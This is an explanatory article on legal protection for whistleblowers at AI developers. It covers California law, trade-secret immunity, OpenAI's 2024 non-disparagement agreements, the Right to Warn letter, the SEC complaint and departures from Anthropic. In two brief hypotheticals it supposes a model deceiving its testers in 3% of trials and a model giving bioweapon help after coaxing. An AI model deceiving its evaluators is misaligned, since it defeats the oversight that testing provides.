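# Legal protection for internal critics and external watchdogs of AI developers

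## How concerns leave an organisation and what the law can protect

A whistleblower is a person with inside knowledge who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. At a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI), this is usually an engineer or researcher who ran the safety tests on an unreleased model, read the logs of an incident, or attended the meeting where managers decided to release the model anyway. Outsiders can have similar knowledge, including independent evaluators whom companies invite to test their models, and academics and campaign groups who test the finished products uninvited. Employment law, contract law and trade-secret law determine what these people may disclose, to whom they may disclose it, and what a company may do to them afterwards. Legislators and judges wrote most of that law with other industries in mind. For example, two of the leading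 California cases concern a paint manufacturer and a nightclub.

In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, the signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the capabilities and limits of their systems, but have only weak obligations to share this with governments and none to share it with civil society. They also wrote that "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient". That claim is mostly right, though lawyers disagree about how far it holds, and their disagreement concerns details of the ordinary protections.

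### Three routes out

An employee can raise a concern internally, with a manager, an ethics hotline or a board committee; externally, with a regulator or another public authority; or publicly, through a journalist, a blog post or social media. People often combine these channels. In 2024 a Microsoft software engineer told both the company's board and the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator, that the image generator Copilot Designer was producing violent content alongside images of children. According to *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025), Microsoft allegedly kept marketing the product without significant changes.

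Whistleblowers tend to take their concerns outside the organisation over time. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020 and fifteen industries. Half of these people made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and over 80% made their last report to someone outside it. The sample is small and contains only people whose reports became famous. It leaves out employees whose managers quietly fixed the problem, so the figures probably overstate how often internal reports fail.

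An internal report keeps secrets safe and reaches the people who could fix the problem fastest, but one of them may have caused it. A regulator is independent of the company but may lack the staff to understand the report or the power to act on it. Publication reaches everyone, including competitors and people who would misuse the information. The legal research group LawAI argues in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* that a law protecting every disclosure would let a company obtain a rival's algorithms by hiring one employee, and could help hostile governments reproduce a dangerous capability. Legislators have therefore protected internal reports and reports to regulators much more readily than publication.

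### Where protection can come from

Most private employment in the United States is "at will", which means that either the employer or the employee may end it at any time, for any reason or none, unless a statute or contract provides otherwise. An AI company therefore doesn't need to justify dismissing a researcher whose memo it dislikes. To challenge the dismissal, the researcher has to find a law that forbids firing someone for that reason.

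The First Amendment does not stop a private AI company from punishing an employee who speaks out, because it restrains only government. By its text it binds Congress, and the Fourteenth Amendment extends it to the states. The Supreme Court restated in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) that it does not reach private parties. A public school board that sacks a teacher for writing to a newspaper may therefore violate the Constitution, as the Court held in *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), but a private AI company that sacks an engineer for the same kind of letter does not. The Constitution also does not generally cancel a promise of silence. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media Co.* (1991), the Court let a man sue two newspapers that had printed his name after promising him anonymity, reasoning that the papers had accepted the restriction themselves. The First Amendment does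 stop the state from punishing someone for criticising an AI company, which is an important but separate protection. Public employees also have stronger statutory protection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that whistleblower protections are generally stronger for them than for private employees, while private companies build most of the large models.

Protection for private staff comes from statute, from contract, or from the company's own promise.

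Federal whistleblower statutes are numerous but narrow. Congress passed the Whistleblower Protection Act for federal employees in 1989, and *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts over fifty other federal statutes that now contain whistleblower provisions, some of which cover private employers. Each covers a particular subject, so railway workers may report breaches of railway safety law and food workers may report breaches of food safety law. An AI researcher is protected under these statutes only if her concern falls within a subject that one of them already covers.

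A contract could protect an employee who raises a concern. The employer can promise in writing not to retaliate (to dismiss, demote, cut pay or otherwise harm someone for raising a concern), or can exempt safety reports from its confidentiality terms. In practice, contracts mostly restrict employees instead. A non-disclosure agreement forbids sharing confidential information, and a non-disparagement clause forbids criticising the company, even with public facts. OpenAI's exit paperwork combined the two until 2024. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower, but LawAI observes that the terms deter people even when a court might reject them, because employees can't be sure in advance. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that staff with confidentiality agreements may also hold back from external reviewers for fear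 of breach, even when the company itself has arranged the conversation.

Companies often promise to protect staff who raise concerns, and such promises are easy to make. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the safety documents that AI companies publish, gave Microsoft 75% for "speak-up culture". In support, it quotes a passage in which Microsoft offers its staff reporting channels, protection from retaliation and the option of anonymity. Such a promise may be sincere and may work for years, but it is weak when the company itself is at fault. InformationWeek quoted Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who signed the 2024 letter, as saying that an employee who finds the company breaking a commitment has "no one to turn to but the company itself".

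### The parts of a whistleblower statute

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, a general whistleblower law, is the statute that matters most to AI staff because most of the leading developers have their headquarters in California. It dates from 1984, and its present text, printed in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), took effect at the start of 2024. Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026) shows no later amendment. Like other whistleblower laws, it forbids retaliation for a protected disclosure, meaning a report that the law shields because of its subject, its recipient and the reporter's reasonable belief. A claim must meet each of these conditions and also show retaliation.

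Section 1102.5 covers employees of both private and public employers. It also covers employees whose employer suspects that they have reported or are about to, and employees whose family member reported. Whistleblower laws often leave out independent contractors. LawAI considers that a mistake for AI in particular, because outside testers and auditors are well placed to notice new risks.

The employee must reasonably believe that the conduct she reports violates a federal or state statute, or a federal, state or local regulation. She is protected even if that belief turns out to be wrong. The section separately protects an employee who refuses to take part in something unlawful.

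At first the law protected only reports to government agencies. In 2013 the legislature added internal reports made to a person with authority over the employee or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list of recipients does not include journalists, outside evaluators or the public.

Justice Liu (2023), writing for the California Supreme Court in the later case *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.*, extended protection for internal complaints by holding that a complaint calling attention to a violation is a disclosure even if the employer already knows about it. A bartender had complained to the owner of her nightclub that he had not paid her for three shifts, and he fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. The lower court had reasoned that she could not "disclose" to him what he already knew. The Supreme Court's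 reading helps AI safety staff more than most employees, because the managers they complain to have usually seen the same test results.

*What the employee must prove, and then the employer.* Dismissed employees rarely have a letter admitting the real reason, so their suits depend on who must prove what, and to what standard. The case that settled this question for section 1102.5 was brought by Wallen Lawson, who stocked PPG paint in hardware stores in Southern California. By his account, his supervisor ordered him in the spring of 2017 to tint slow-selling paint to shades no customer had requested, so that the store would have to sell it at a discount and PPG would avoid buying it back. Lawson sent two anonymous complaints to the company's ethics hotline and told the supervisor directly that he would not do it. PPG investigated and told the supervisor to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson.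 Lawson was also missing sales targets, and PPG had put him on a performance plan. Some months later, the supervisor and the supervisor's boss recommended dismissing Lawson, and PPG fired him.

The federal trial court applied a three-step test borrowed from discrimination law. The employee makes an initial case, the employer states a legitimate reason, and the employee must then show that the reason is a pretext. Lawson's poor scores were real, he couldn't show pretext, and he lost without a trial. On appeal, the federal judges asked California's highest court which test applies. Justice Kruger (2022), in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc*, answered that it is a different test, which has been in the Labor Code since 2003. The employee must show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the report was a *contributing factor* in the dismissal, even if legitimate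 factors also contributed. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee for independent reasons even without the report.

Under the old test, an employer wins if it has a genuine reason, and a large company can nearly always find one. AI researchers routinely handle confidential material, so a breach of information-handling rules is an obvious reason to cite. OpenAI gave that reason for dismissing three safety researchers in autumn 2026, and the researchers dispute it. Under the test in *Lawson*, the company must also show that it would have acted on its reason even if the employee had not raised concerns, so how it treated other people who broke the same rule becomes relevant.

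An employee who wins under section 1102.5 can recover damages, and the court may add attorney's fees. The employer also faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, payable to the employee. In the nightclub case, the state's labour enforcement agency also proposed lost wages and reinstatement. Some federal statutes provide a reward for the person who reported, while others give only a right to sue. A $10,000 penalty is a significant sum for a bartender but negligible for a researcher paid largely in company shares. The value of the researcher's claim depends on whether the damages include those shares.

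### Confidential information

Trade secret law complicates disclosure. A trade secret is information that a company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret and that has economic value because it is secret. Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) clearly qualify, and a company could argue that training methods and many internal test results do too. Wrongfully disclosing such material can lead to a lawsuit. The federal criminal statute allows up to ten years in prison for someone who takes a trade secret for the economic benefit of anyone but its owner, knowing that this will injure the owner. Few whistleblowers would fit that description, but the threat alone can keep a person quiet.

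Since 2016, section 1833(b) of title 18 (GovInfo, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*) has protected people from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also protects people who include the secret in a court filing made under seal. Contractors and consultants have the same immunity as employees. Employers must mention the immunity in any agreement about confidential information, and an employer that doesn't can't recover punitive damages or attorney's fees from an employee it did not notify.

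Suppose a researcher believes that her company has broken export-control law and has internal documents that support this belief. The immunity lets her give them in confidence to a federal official or her own lawyer, but it does not cover giving them to a reporter. It also does not excuse her if she obtained them by opening files she had no right to open. The immunity protects her only from liability under trade-secret law, and the provision does not ban the company from dismissing her.

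For protection from dismissal, she would have to rely on section 1102.5, but subdivision (g) excludes an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secret information. A company could argue that it fired her for such a violation. She can't know beforehand whether a court would accept that argument when she gave the information to a federal official.

Subdivision (a) also has a weakness. It forbids any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents reporting but does not mention contracts. LawAI, discussing a bill that used the same phrase, thought it probably would not cover an individually signed non-disclosure agreement.

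### Dangers that break no law

Section 1102.5 protects reports of illegal conduct, and the trade-secret immunity depends on a suspected violation of law. This rule is tolerable for a hospital or a bank, because decades of regulation have made most of the dangerous things they could do illegal. AI is far less regulated, so a company can do something very dangerous without breaking the law.

LawAI gives the standard example. Internal tests show that a model, with a little coaxing, gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, but the company releases it anyway. An employee who worked on the tests wants to tell the government. Section 1102.5 does not protect her unless the release violated a statute or rule. The Harvard law student Ben Gantt offers a less extreme case. An employee who had disclosed early on that some chatbots induce emotional attachment in users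 and contribute to psychotic episodes would have been reporting a serious harm to public health, but quite possibly not an offence.

Lawyers disagree about how wide the gap is. In TechTarget's *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws*, Stephen Kohn, an attorney who represents whistleblowers, pointed to the judge-made "public policy" exception to at-will employment. Courts in about 45 states, including California, recognise this exception, which bars employers from dismissing someone for a reason that offends an established public policy. Kohn thought it should cover an employee with a valid concern about a catastrophic impact, even without proof of a violation. Geoffrey Rapp, a law professor at the University of Toledo, saw little protection in federal law unless the employee could fit the concern under an existing statute. The securities laws might apply, for instance,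 if the employee could show that the company had lied to its investors about the risk.

The two claims are compatible, since one was about the states and the other about the federal government, but Kohn's route is less reliable than it sounds. The exception varies from state to state and depends heavily on the facts, and LawAI points out that even with a lawyer's help an employee often can't predict whether it will apply. It may therefore win her a lawsuit without having given her the confidence to speak in the first place. Rapp's route protects the employee for reporting that the company lied to investors, not for reporting the danger itself. Oddly, this means a company that told its shareholders about a reckless plan would be less exposed to protected reports from its staff than one that lied about it.

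Broader rules already exist. Illinois protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety, and the federal Whistleblower Protection Act uses nearly the same words for government staff. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, and a federal bill introduced the same year both adapt the idea to AI.

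Even this formula fits AI awkwardly. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that experts disagree widely about the risks from powerful AI and that the nature and timing of those risks are hard to predict, so an employee may struggle to show that a danger is "specific". A leaking chemical tank is a specific danger, but if a model deceived its testers in 3% of trials, two competent researchers could disagree about what that shows. The same work describes a proposal to ask only whether the employee reasonably believed that disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophic incident. This test would cover the uncertain cases, but it would also cover many ordinary disagreements between colleagues about risk, so a legislature that adopted it would probably want to confine such reports to a secure government office.

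### Leaving, speaking, and the price of each

An employee who loses faith in the company can also leave. The economist Albert Hirschman described this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of a declining firm, organisation or state can leave it (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Management can learn from exits that something is wrong, but complaints can also explain what it is. Hirschman expected people to complain less when leaving is easier, though loyalty keeps some of them there long enough to speak up. In his example of a declining state school, the parents who care most about quality are the first to move their children to private schools, so the school loses the people who could have explained what had gone wrong.

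AI companies are exposed to the same loss. A safety researcher with a good name can usually find another job, and those most troubled by what they see have the most reason to look for one. If they leave quietly, the company keeps the staff who were less troubled, and outsiders learn only that someone changed jobs. But exit and voice can also combine. In 1993, Hirschman described how the flight of East Germans in 1989 drove those who stayed to protest. In 2026 a researcher left Anthropic with dire warnings about where the technology was heading, and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the resignation caught the attention of lawmakers. Such a resignation informs outsiders only if the person leaving is free to give reasons. A non-disparagement clause in an exit agreement is particularly damaging because it lets people leave but stops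 them from voicing their concerns.

For someone who means to speak, the law changes the price. A simple formula shows how:

expected loss = p × L × (1 − w × r)

Here p is the chance that the employer retaliates, L is what the employee loses if it does, w is the chance that she wins a legal claim, and r is the share of the loss that a winner gets back. As an invented example, suppose p is 0.5, L is $2 million in salary and shares, and r is 0.8. Under a weak statute, with w at 0.2, the claim returns on average 16% of the loss, and speaking costs her an expected $0.84 million. Under a strong one, with w at 0.6, it returns 48%, so tripling her chance of winning cuts the expected cost by a little over a third, to $0.52 million.

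Halving the chance of retaliation does more. With p at 0.25 and the weak statute still in place, the figure is $0.42 million. This is an argument for anonymous channels, but only where the employer can't identify who reported, which may not be the case in a team of six people who all saw the same test result. The formula also treats p and w as independent, but an employer that expects to lose in court has a reason not to retaliate. A strong statute may do most of its good by deterring retaliation.

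The arithmetic leaves out several things, most of which make matters worse for the employee. One is delay. PPG fired Lawson in 2017, and he didn't get a ruling on which test should apply to his claim until January 2022. If the $2 million employee recovers her money five years late, without interest, and discounts the future at 5% a year, the $0.52 million rises to about $0.62 million. Another is damage to her reputation, because a court can order back pay but can't make the rest of a small industry want to hire her. Beri and Baker found retaliation in 57–67% of their cases and harm to career prospects in 43–57%, with the ranges reflecting cases where the record was unclear. Famous cases are probably worse than average, so these figures are poor estimates of p for an ordinary employee, though they suggest that the made-up value of 0.5 was not far-fetched.

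The formula's last and largest omission is the good that the report does, which is left out because almost none of it goes to the person reporting. If her warning prevents a disaster, the benefit is spread over everyone who would have been harmed, and she still has the $0.52 million loss. An employee who counted only her own money would stay silent under either statute. People do speak, and Beri and Baker found apparently moral motives in at least 87% of their cases, but their list could include only people who had spoken, not those who did the calculation and kept quiet.

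## OpenAI's exit agreements and their withdrawal in 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. Former employees normally have less to fear from speaking out than current ones, because their old employer can't demote or dismiss them, but OpenAI could still threaten to take away their shares.

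Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019. Few people outside the company had heard of it because the agreement was secret. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at the news site Vox, broke the story on 17 May 2024. She wrote that the agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging it existed was a violation (quoted in Willison, 2024).

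This secrecy caused further harm. Job applicants couldn't consider a term that nobody was free to tell them about, and current employees might not see the paperwork until they resigned. Outsiders who noticed that former OpenAI staff seldom complained about the company couldn't tell whether those people were content or had signed an agreement not to criticize it.

### How the contract worked

Employees at companies like OpenAI often receive most of their pay as equity, which vests (becomes theirs) in stages as they keep working. They tend to think of vested equity as they would salary already in the bank.

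American courts generally enforce a promise only if the person making it gets something in return, which lawyers call consideration. An employee who promises not to criticise her old firm usually gets severance pay in exchange. OpenAI's agreement instead named the employee's vested equity as the consideration. That consideration looks weak, because a company gives up nothing by letting someone keep what she already owns.

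OpenAI had a partial answer, which was that the equity had arguably always carried a condition. On 10 April 2023, chief executive Sam Altman signed the founding documents of the holding company that managed OpenAI's equity. Under those documents, a former employee would lose her vested units unless she signed a "general release" within 60 days. But a general release is ordinarily a promise not to sue over past events, and does not restrict criticism. An employee could have argued that she owed only an ordinary release, and OpenAI could have replied that its documents defined the term more broadly. There was no ruling on the dispute because OpenAI withdrew the clause first.

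Other laws limited such clauses. Since 2022, California has required non-disparagement terms in exit agreements to leave people free to discuss unlawful acts in the workplace. This would not have helped an OpenAI researcher who was worried about something dangerous but legal. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal labour law, held in *McLaren Macomb* (2023) that an employer breaks the law merely by offering staff a severance agreement with a broad non-disparagement clause, but the decision did not cover managers.

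Most people signed anyway, and the way OpenAI presented the agreement helps explain why. In two cases that Vox examined, the offer expired after seven days. California requires employers to allow at least five business days for consulting a lawyer, so OpenAI gave employees roughly the legal minimum to read long, complicated documents. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that the agreement had to be signed within seven days. Another employee, who asked for two more weeks, was told that not signing "could impact your equity".

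One former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped telling him that it could cancel his equity and instead told him that he would be ineligible for future tender offers, in which investors buy shares from current and former staff. Because OpenAI was unlisted, former employees could generally sell their shares only when the company arranged a tender offer, and the holding company's documents let OpenAI decide who took part. A former employee of a listed company such as Google can sell shares on any trading day without the company's permission. A former OpenAI employee excluded from every tender offer would still own the shares but would generally be unable to turn them into cash.

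Suppose a former employee has a $2 million stake in OpenAI. She thinks that if she refuses to sign the exit agreement, there is a 10% chance that OpenAI will cancel her stake and, if it doesn't, a 20% chance that it will bar her from every sale. If she treats a permanent bar as a total loss, refusing costs her an expected $0.56 million. A credible promise never to cancel vested equity lowers this only to $0.4 million. The calculation overstates the loss if the company later lists on a stock exchange. If she signs, breaking the agreement would put the same equity at risk for as long as she holds it.

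### Kokotajlo's refusal and the reports of May 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecasting and governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign its exit agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, and he said it was about 85% of his family's net worth. He then wrote on a public forum that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Piper's first report drew on his case.

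Altman apologised the next day in a post, which Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. He invited worried former employees to contact him, but doing so would identify them to the chief executive as people who might want to criticise the company.

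On 22 May Vox published the documents, including the holding-company papers with Altman's signature. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took them as a sign that Altman did know. They show only that he signed papers containing the power, and chief executives sometimes sign papers they have not read closely. But Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition, so at least one senior executive had signed the threat itself. Kwon told staff that the team had caught the problem about a month earlier, which would mean OpenAI knew about it for weeks before Vox made it public.

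The same evening, OpenAI announced that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and releasing former employees from the ones they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticise the employee, which gives the employee something new in return and makes the contract easier to enforce. People who had negotiated their own departures, probably the more senior ones, were the most likely to have such a clause. The release also left confidentiality agreements in force, so former staff who could now call OpenAI reckless still could not freely publish the internal test results that had led them to think so.

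OpenAI was less definite about tender offers. It told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price regardless of where they worked, and that it did not expect this to change.

The company emailed the releases individually, so outsiders couldn't see who had received one. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post written soon afterwards, noted that few people had publicly confirmed a release, and proposed adapting a method used by some internet companies. Those companies used to state on their websites that they had never received a secret warrant for customer data. If a warrant arrived, the company could delete the statement without disclosing the warrant, and attentive readers would infer that it had received one. Similarly, a former employee could state publicly that no agreement prevents her from criticising OpenAI. The method works only if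 most people who are free to criticise the company make the statement, since otherwise a missing statement might just mean that someone neglected to make it.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen people signed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI announced the release. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two had worked at Google DeepMind, one of them after working at Anthropic. Six signatories stayed anonymous. Four of these still worked at OpenAI, so something other than an exit agreement was keeping them from using their names.

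The signatories asked companies for four commitments. First, companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. Second, they would provide an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Third, they would support a culture in which staff could criticise openly, as long as they protected trade secrets. Fourth, they would not retaliate against employees who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

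OpenAI had just conceded much of the first request. The fourth was the hardest for any company to accept, because the letter offered no neutral judge of whether the other processes had failed. An employee might think a process had failed merely because her manager rejected her concern, but a company that alone judges its process will nearly always find that it worked. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and had recently formed a Safety and Security Committee with Altman as a member, but neither was much use to an employee whose concern was about Altman.

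The letter described no specific incident, though some signatories went further in interviews. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes remarks to The New York Times by Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. He accused the company of "recklessly racing" to build AGI first. He also told the newspaper that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety board the two companies shared. Microsoft first disputed this and then confirmed it. His disclosure gave the public a checkable example of a safety procedure that had failed.

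### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

One or more anonymous whistleblowers also filed a complaint about the agreements in June 2024 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They followed it with a letter to the SEC's chair on 1 July. Their law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, set out the case on 13 July in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024).

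The complaint was based on Rule 21F-17(a), which the SEC adopted in 2011. According to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026), the rule prohibits anyone from taking "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, counts as impeding. The SEC does not have to show that anyone stayed silent as a result. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, it penalised the engineering company KBR over the wording of a confidentiality statement, while acknowledging that it knew of nobody whom the wording had stopped from contacting SEC staff. The rule also covers unlisted companies, and the SEC applied it to one, Monolith Resources, in 2023.

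According to the whistleblowers' letter, OpenAI's agreements broke the rule because they made no exception to their non-disparagement clauses for reports to the SEC, required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, had to be kept confidential themselves, and made employees give up the financial awards that Congress created for whistleblowers. The whistleblowers asked the SEC to review all of OpenAI's agreements containing non-disclosure terms, make the company inform past and current employees of their rights, and fine it for each improper agreement. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

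That reply would not have ended the matter. KBR had also agreed to correct its wording, and the SEC sanctioned it all the same.

Charles Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa who has campaigned on whistleblowing for decades, took up the complaint. He said that OpenAI's practices appeared to have a "chilling effect", according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. A chilling effect occurs when people who have not been punished stay silent because they have seen what happens to others. In a letter to Altman on 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had changed the agreements and how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. The number of requests matters because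 a rule requiring consent can silence people even if the company never refuses anyone. Zero requests might mean that nobody had anything to report, or that nobody wanted to tell the company first.

WhatJobs' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint Over Safety Risks* reported that the SEC had responded to the complaint but that it was unclear whether the agency had opened an investigation. No penalty against OpenAI over the agreements has become public.

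A penalty might have cost OpenAI little. J.P. Morgan paid $18 million in January 2024 for breaking the rule, but Morrison Foerster describes a much smaller settlement in May 2026. The retailer Foot Locker paid $148,000, or $1,000 per contract, over separation agreements that made 148 former employees waive whistleblower awards. At that rate, 500 offending agreements (an invented number) would have cost OpenAI $500,000, about a quarter of what Kokotajlo alone stood to lose.

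The rule also protects only communication with the SEC about securities law, so it gives employees no right to speak to journalists or to warn other agencies about a dangerous model. OpenAI could have cured much of the breach by adding one sentence exempting reports to the SEC, and still kept the lifelong ban on public criticism, which it dropped because of press coverage.

### What former staff said before and after

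Former OpenAI employees criticised the company in public far more often after May 2024 than before. The table lists some of the main occasions.

| Date | Who spoke | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Jan Leike, who had just resigned as co-leader of a safety team | Safety had taken a back seat to products |
| 24 May 2024 | Jacob Hilton, who left in 2023 | He had signed a secret non-disparagement agreement only to keep his vested equity |
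| 17 September 2024 | William Saunders, to a Senate subcommittee | For long periods, hundreds of engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen models including GPT-4 |
| 23 October 2024 | Miles Brundage, in an essay on leaving | Neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI |
| 11 April 2025 | Twelve former employees, in a court brief | OpenAI was abandoning the non-profit mission that had attracted them |
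| 28 October 2025 | Steven Adler, in The New York Times | The public should not take OpenAI's word that it had dealt with its products' mental-health risks |

Hilton's case is the clearest evidence that the release mattered. He kept quiet about his agreement for about a year, then described it publicly as soon as OpenAI released him. Eleven days later, he signed the "Right to Warn" letter under his own name.

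The 2025 brief also contains statements that the old clause would have forbidden. The twelve asked a federal judge to hear them in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, reported a declaration by one of them, Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic. Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" and accused him of lying to employees about how much he knew of the non-disparagement agreements. He used the clause, which its critics could not mention before May 2024, as evidence about Altman's character.

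But the release can't explain everything in the table. Leike posted his criticism five days before OpenAI announced the release. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, so he had no promise to be released from, though OpenAI's assurance about his equity must have made speaking easier. Several other things changed at about the same time. OpenAI was growing quickly, so more people were leaving, and the number of critics would have risen even if the proportion who spoke had stayed the same. Newspapers had become much more eager to print what they said. Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's plan to restructure gave former staff an occasion to speak and something specific to oppose. Less than two weeks after the brief, former employees joined well-known academics in an open letter against the restructuring, as Fortune reported. In June 2025, two watchdog groups collected insider accounts, legal documents and press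 coverage in "The OpenAI Files", which Nolan (2025) described as questioning the company's commitment to safety.

The names on the brief help a little to separate these causes. Four of the twelve (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Carroll Wainwright) had already signed the "Right to Warn" letter by name. At least three of the others (Adler, Rosemary Campbell and Richard Ngo) left OpenAI in late 2024, after it had dropped the clause from its standard paperwork. They did not need to be released from the clause, but they might have faced the old agreement if they had resigned a year earlier. The withdrawal probably helped people who had not yet left as much as it helped those who had.

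Still, twelve is a small fraction of the hundreds of people who had left by then. Most said nothing, whether because they were content, cautious or uninterested. Their equity gave them a reason to keep quiet even without a clause requiring silence, since harming the company would also reduce the value of their shares. Markov told Goldman that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI shares and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

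### Anthropic, and a resignation without equity

Anthropic also used non-disparagement agreements but, unlike OpenAI, never tied them to vested equity. In July 2024, after a forum user claimed that some former Anthropic staff had signed secret non-disparagement agreements, co-founder Sam McCandlish replied publicly. He said that Anthropic had by default put non-disparagement terms into severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States, that this conflicted with the company's mission, and that it had been removing the terms since June. He also said that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against people raising safety concerns. Anthropic employees who checked their employment contracts had found no such clause, but this was weak evidence because employees see a severance agreement only when they leave.

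In October 2024 Anthropic committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy (its main safety document) not to impose non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. Any non-disparagement clause it did use would let people raise such concerns and disclose that the clause existed.

Relative to its size, Anthropic produced no more public critics than OpenAI, which suggests that exit clauses were not the main cause of silence. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, described him as one of the first Anthropic employees to leave over concerns about AI safety. The most likely explanation is that people at Anthropic had less to complain about, or believed they did. Coxon had moved there from OpenAI earlier that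 year because of its reputation for safety, and he still thought its efforts were sincere when he left. He resigned because he concluded that no company could build AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, and its shares vest after six. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Mills contrasted him with researchers who had resigned from other companies after years of work, and presumably after their shares had vested. Leaving early made him more credible, since he had given up money and could no longer profit from the company's success. He also had no vested Anthropic shares for the company to threaten. He still held shares in OpenAI, so he kept a financial interest in the industry he was criticising.

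Mills does not report what terms, if any, Coxon agreed to when he left. Anthropic's 2024 commitments, if they still applied, would have let him speak about safety regardless. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to race would do later. Whistleblower statutes that depend on a violation of law would not have covered that warning, and neither would Rule 21F-17. But he needed little protection, because he alleged no misconduct and disclosed no secrets.

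Current employees also spoke out. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Two months earlier, in July 2026, current staff at AI companies had published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Exit clauses do not bind current employees, who still have a salary and unvested shares to lose. Hubinger's reply suggests that a senior researcher at Anthropic could agree in public with severe criticism of the industry that included his own employer. It is weaker evidence of how a junior employee who disclosed an embarrassing test result would be treated.

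### The policies that replaced the clauses

OpenAI published a "Raising Concerns Policy" in October 2024. In it, the company lists the people and the hotline that staff can contact, promises not to retaliate against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, and tells employees that they may report to government agencies. Anthropic has also published a whistleblowing policy. In its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, it separately promised an anonymous process for reporting violations of its own safety rules.

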